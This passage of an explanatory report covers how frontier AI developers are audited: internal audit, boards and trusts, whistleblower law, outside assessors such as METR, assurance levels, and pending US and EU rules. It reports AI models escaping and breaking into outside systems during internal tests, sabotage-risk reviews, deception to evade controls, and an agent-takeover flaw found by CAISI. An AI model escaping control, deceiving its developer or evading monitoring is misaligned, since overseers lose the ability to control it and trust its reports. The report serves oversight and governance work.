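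| The systems around it | Access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve, stop or override a decision | Slowly | Low | Low |

The researchers note that developers already commission outside tests of their models, but they found little evidence that anyone provides similar assurance about company-wide governance. The ratings suggest that governance is also the cheapest place to start. An auditor could, for example, report a staged escape from a test and time how long the news takes to reach someone with the power to stop the escape. If OpenAI had held such a drill in the spring, it might have discovered the problem that delayed its response in the summer.

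A developer could hire its own auditors, use an outside firm, or combine the two. In-house auditors can see secret material with less risk of a leak, but they depend on the company for their careers. The paper favours a mixture, with an in-house chief audit executive and outside specialists for some of the work. The executive could decide which specialists see the most sensitive information.

The auditors' access limits what they can conclude. Policies and organisation charts show how a company is supposed to work, while interviews, incident records and system logs show what happens in practice. An auditor who had seen only OpenAI's written procedures would not have learned about the June alert. The paper suggests protecting secrets by giving auditors temporary access or having them work in a secure room.

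Annual audits would often be too slow. The paper cites an average of about 110 days between major model releases, so a yearly audit of a model's safeguards would happen about once every three releases. The paper recommends varying the schedule by subject. A company might check its escalation rules once a year but monitor access to unreleased models continuously.

It is hard to establish which frontier developers have internal auditors who examine model tests or release decisions. Internal audit is standard at large listed companies, and both Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have it, but that doesn't show that their auditors do this work. OpenAI names two reviewers of its response to the Hugging Face incident, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. Neither is an internal audit department, since the first advises the company's leadership and the second supervises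 it.

### Boards and trusts

A board committee can overrule an executive who wants to release a model too soon, but only if it hears about the problem. Information can get lost well below the board, as it did in the Hugging Face incident, when the managers leading the July response did not know what another team had seen in May. Dixon's council was vulnerable in the same way because it relied on the comptroller for its information.

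Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of its board and may not directly hold the company's stock. The stock restriction reduces one financial motive for approving a risky release. It doesn't give the trustees their own view of the company's tests, so they too depend on what others tell them. An internal auditor who could report directly to the board or the trust would address that dependence more directly than another independent director would.

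Outside investigators can also give a board information that managers have not filtered, though they may have little time. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) based *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

### Official rules on internal roles and whistleblowing

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to requiring internal audit. According to Gomez and colleagues, signatories must decide and document who is responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and report the results to the board or its equivalent. They can use either an internal department or an outside firm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta declined.

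American guidance is more specific about who should review AI systems. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office similarly requires federal agencies that use AI in high-impact decisions to use reviewers who were not directly involved in developing the system. An in-house safety team could meet either standard.

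California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give whoever made a report monthly updates, and inform directors and officers about reports at least every quarter.

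The monthly updates address a weakness seen at Barings, where managers accepted a warning and then did nothing about it. An employee who hears every month that nothing has been done will at least know to take the concern elsewhere. A large share of frauds come to light through tips, which also suggests that a channel for reporting concerns could be useful, although a colleague who notices theft is in a different position from an engineer who notices a strange log entry.

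The law's main protection covers catastrophic risks, defined as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The OpenAI team that noticed messages in a software store in May probably would not have considered them a catastrophic risk. Even if it had, a quarterly report might not have reached the directors until after the break-in. Companies also need a routine way for staff to report minor oddities to someone who can pause a test the same day. OpenAI's planned procedure for misalignment incidents covers employee reports as well as automated alerts, and is meant to settle who has the authority to stop the work.

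## Outside assessors of AI developers: access, payment and legal duties

A developer that has trouble judging its own models impartially can turn to outside assessors, people or organizations that test its models or examine its safety practices. Developers hire some assessors and cooperate voluntarily with others. The US Congress is considering bills that would require the largest companies to undergo outside assessment.

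Outside assessors have found real faults, and developers have fixed some of them. But developers have mostly decided which assessors get access and what they see, and in some cases could have stopped them from publishing. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to worry about this, since pollution auditors there became much more honest under a system in which factories no longer chose or paid them.

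### Contractors, government institutes and rivals

Contracted assessors work under agreements with the developer. Some are companies that charge a fee, such as Irregular, which built the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems. Others are non-profits, such as METR, which has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the public rarely sees the terms of these agreements, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

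Government institutes usually need a developer's permission to test its models, though they don't need its money. Two of the most active are Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. In 2025, the British institute tried to defeat the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes and versions of the models without the usual safeguards. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its products in response to some. The same year, CAISI found that an attacker could combine flaws in ChatGPT Agent to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

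These cases are good evidence that outside testing can make a product safer, because the developer had missed the faults and then corrected them. But OpenAI published both accounts, and a developer has less reason to publicise tests that ended in a dispute. Money also limits what the institutes can do. CAISI's annual budget was $15 million, and a draft bill would have authorised $100 million, according to a June summary of the bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

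Competing developers can also test each other's models. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but also made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, helped with simulated misuse more readily than Anthropic's models did.

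A rival already has the necessary skills and computers, and each company learns which tests the other considers important. But these tests could not have prevented a release, because the models were already public. Two companies that test each other are also tempted to go easy on each other, just as two small offices that swap reconciliations are. Competition could instead lead them to exaggerate a rival's faults. Developers are unlikely to show each other their unreleased models or training methods, so reciprocal tests will probably remain shallower than the best contracted ones.

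### What METR's reviews disputed and changed

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its own models. For the first, a pilot, Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe.

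METR (2026) again saw the full text when it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and it asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It also judged the redactions, including whether Anthropic had reasonably balanced its own interests against the public's. Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing passages would change their minds, so they benefit from an assessor who has read both versions.

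METR's next review contained a more serious disagreement. In February, Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research was very low. The model had already reached the top scores on most of the relevant tests, so those tests no longer showed how close it was to replacing a researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 employees whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

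METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. The survey's title and wording also hinted at the answer the company expected.

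Five of the 16 employees at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Following up only with worried respondents can bias the results even if nobody pressures them. If some people misread the question in each direction, the company will correct the mistakes that made the model look dangerous and leave the ones that made it look safe. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's claim about all the participants was inaccurate.

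METR also disputed Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but METR argued that a model that ran every experiment could still speed up AI development enormously, even if people chose the direction.

In the summary of its original review, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research during months of public use. Evidence from public use doesn't exist before a release, so the review could improve the public record and the next survey, but it could not have been a preventive control on Opus 4.6.

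The work took about nine weeks, from 6 March to publication on 8 May, which is more than half the average interval between major model releases. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements after 19 days and a draft after about six weeks. It published two versions, which kept the original mistake visible. One addressed Anthropic's report as written, and the other allowed for expected corrections, including a clearer account of the employee who had not answered.

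Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. It let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, which gave the public some protection against a veto because people would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information, but Anthropic kept its veto for at least one of the August reviews.

METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the danger that AI agents could escape control inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. A review of a published report might never cover such models. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its confidential evidence METR made public, but METR said the companies had no editorial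 control. METR also said the companies had withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

A board could commission an outside assessment itself. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so.

### Four levels of assurance

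A favourable review after three weeks of questioning a chatbot deserves less trust than one after a year inside the company, but the company could call either one an independent audit in a press release. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. The costs are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the assessor can examine | What the assessor can detect | What the assessor would probably miss |
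|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out, differences between policy and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Internal records, samples of logs, staff from several teams | Negligence, selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs |
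| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, relevant staff and safety communications | Most concealment, major hidden training runs | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records of all computing, facilities inspected at short notice | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

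At AAL-1, the assessor takes most of the company's statements on trust. It might conclude that it found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the assessor repeats a sample of the company's tests and might confirm that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. In the PCAOB's terms, this is a move from inquiry towards re-performance.

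The levels also roughly match different kinds of failure. AAL-1 is best suited to finding honest errors. An assessor at AAL-2 can find the negligence and selective reporting that motivated blindness tends to produce, but only an assessor at AAL-3 or above can expect to catch a company that is trying to deceive. A company's customers might be satisfied with AAL-2, while a rival government that suspected the company of cheating on a treaty would need AAL-4.

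Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessor can judge one system correctly and still misjudge the company as a whole. A developer with a carefully protected public product may also have an internal model with wider access and fewer safeguards. It may add a tool or relax a filter the week after the assessment. It may protect the product well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where a thief can copy them.

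In the break-ins of summer 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped during internal tests, so an AAL-1 assessment of a released product would probably not have covered the systems involved. An AAL-2 assessor reads records of earlier incidents and talks to staff in several teams. They might have heard about OpenAI's early warnings, but only if the sample had included the relevant team or log.

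AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, mainly because a company cannot easily prove what it has not done. To show that it has no secret model, it would have to account for nearly all of its computing power. If a company has 100,000 AI chips and its records are accurate to within 5%, a hidden project on 2,000 chips would be too small to notice. More precise accounting would require records that the company cannot alter without leaving a trace, and a way to verify that each chip did the work recorded for it. At AAL-4, inspectors would also destroy a sample of chips to check for tampering.

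Giving assessors access to a model's weights creates a risk that they will leak or steal them. One solution is to run the assessor's tests inside a sealed part of a chip, which hides the tests from the company and prevents the assessor from copying the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. The last two dates depended on large investments starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody has yet compared the levels by planting faults at a developer and counting how many an assessor finds at each level.

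### Letting the developer choose

In the simplest system, the developer chooses and pays its assessor, as listed companies do with their financial auditors. Work can start quickly, and the developer can share secrets with people it trusts. It can also choose someone who already understands its systems.

Letting a developer choose its assessor can distort the result even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a model has crossed a danger threshold, and any qualified assessor has an 80% chance of saying so. An assessor assigned at random then has a 20% chance of wrongly approving the model. But suppose the developer can guess from three assessors' earlier work how each would judge it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one would approve it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With five assessors, it is 67%. Paying the assessor from a central fund would not solve this problem if the developer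 still chose the assessor.

Many proposals would have governments license the assessors. Lawmakers would set the safety outcomes, and private "independent verification organisations" would compete to certify developers. Supporters argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology than a government agency and can update technical standards faster. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would still typically select and pay the verifiers, who could win business by being lenient.

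A regulator's threat to revoke a lenient verifier's licence works only if someone repeats part of the verifier's work and notices when it is wrong. Gujarat's pollution auditors faced that threat under the old system, and many still filed false reports. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw accreditation. They also recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between developers and assessors.

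### A clearinghouse or an insurer

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit assessors, pay them from industry fees, and assign them neutrally. Developers would no longer choose their assessors or pay them directly. Of the main proposals, this is the closest to the reform that worked in Gujarat.

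But the fees would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. Congress could make participation compulsory, but developers would then have to reveal their secrets to assessors they had not chosen. Assessors who worked for several rivals might also carry ideas from one to another, even by accident. Developers could reduce that risk by making assessors work on site or on monitored computers. The Federation of American Scientists makes its proposal partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, but a federal clearinghouse could come under the same political pressure.

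AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer would examine a developer before agreeing to cover it, and would have to pay the claims if it overlooked a danger, whereas a lenient verifier might only lose its reputation years later.

Compulsory insurance should work best for harms that are frequent enough for insurers to learn from and small enough for them to pay for. It is less convincing for catastrophes, because an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $1 billion one. Insurers also have little experience with frontier AI, and some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks. They would need to hire skilled assessors too, so compulsory insurance would change who employs the assessors, but they would still be scarce.

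### Scarce expertise and the assessors' own interests

All of these systems depend on having enough people who can do the work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most. Many people with the right skills have worked for a developer or might want to. A long waiting period before they can assess a former employer would make them more independent but would leave fewer assessors available.

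Assessors also have their own interests. The many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include people at METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, organisations that could gain work if more developers needed assessments. A non-profit that charges nothing may still depend on a developer's goodwill, because the developer could respond to a harsh report by denying it access to the next model. Some assessors took up the work because they fear an AI catastrophe, which could bias them towards harsher reports.

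METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey is mildly reassuring on both points, because a reviewer anxious to please Anthropic would probably have criticized the survey less harshly, and one determined to find danger would not have agreed that the risk was very low. Having a second assessor repeat part of the work without knowing the first one's results would be more informative. Repeating a fifth of an AAL-1 assessment would cost $60,000 to $120,000 if it cost a fifth as much as the full assessment.

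### What European and state laws require

The European Union has gone further than the United States in requiring outside evaluation. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. There are two main exceptions. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if it can show that the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It is also excused if it searched early enough and couldn't find anyone qualified, though it then has to allow for the added uncertainty.

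Both exceptions are reasonable when assessors are scarce, but each relies on the developer's judgement. As a stronger check, the European Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors and how much those assessors were involved in examining each new frontier model. It doesn't require developers to use outside assessors. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

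Other states are experimenting with licensed verifiers. According to AI Frontiers, a Connecticut law enacted in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers in a multi-year pilot. Their certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea. California's SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, failed in the 2026 session.

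Rewarding certification in court encourages developers to seek it without requiring it. It also makes a lenient certificate more valuable, especially if the certificate blocks lawsuits altogether. Connecticut's weaker protection for developers still lets injured people argue that the verifier was wrong.

### Bills in Congress and the White House accord

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest US developers to hire licensed verification organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal officials. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI supported the audit requirement, the first time the company had backed a federal mandate of this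 kind.

The July version would create a new under secretary in the Commerce Department to license and oversee the verifiers. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, so the first licensed audits would come some time after the bill became law. Developers would also have to report "critical safety incidents", which the bill defines to include loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls "outside a designed evaluation". The models that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 did so during evaluations, so officials would have to decide whether a similar break-in counted as loss of control.

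The sponsors have since diverged. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, representing the leading Republican sponsor, promoted the July bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws and that Obernolte had not formally joined it. They also compared the revised bill with two newer proposals.

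| Proposal | Who would test models | Main federal power | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Trahan (Democrat) |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Must approve advanced models before release | Schiff (Democrat) |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Can block models that seem unacceptably dangerous, and sets safety standards | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |

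Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would do the most to stop developers from choosing their own assessors. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so they would cover the period in which the 2026 break-ins happened. But evaluators who spend years inside one company may grow close to its staff, and Boeing's history shows that an agency with too few experts may hand the work back to the manufacturer. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Congress had passed none of the three proposals by early December, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027.

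The federal government is relying on a voluntary agreement. In September, leading AI companies promised President Trump that they would work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

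The agreement originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety monitoring team by 31 December. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, even if the auditor had not yet examined anything.
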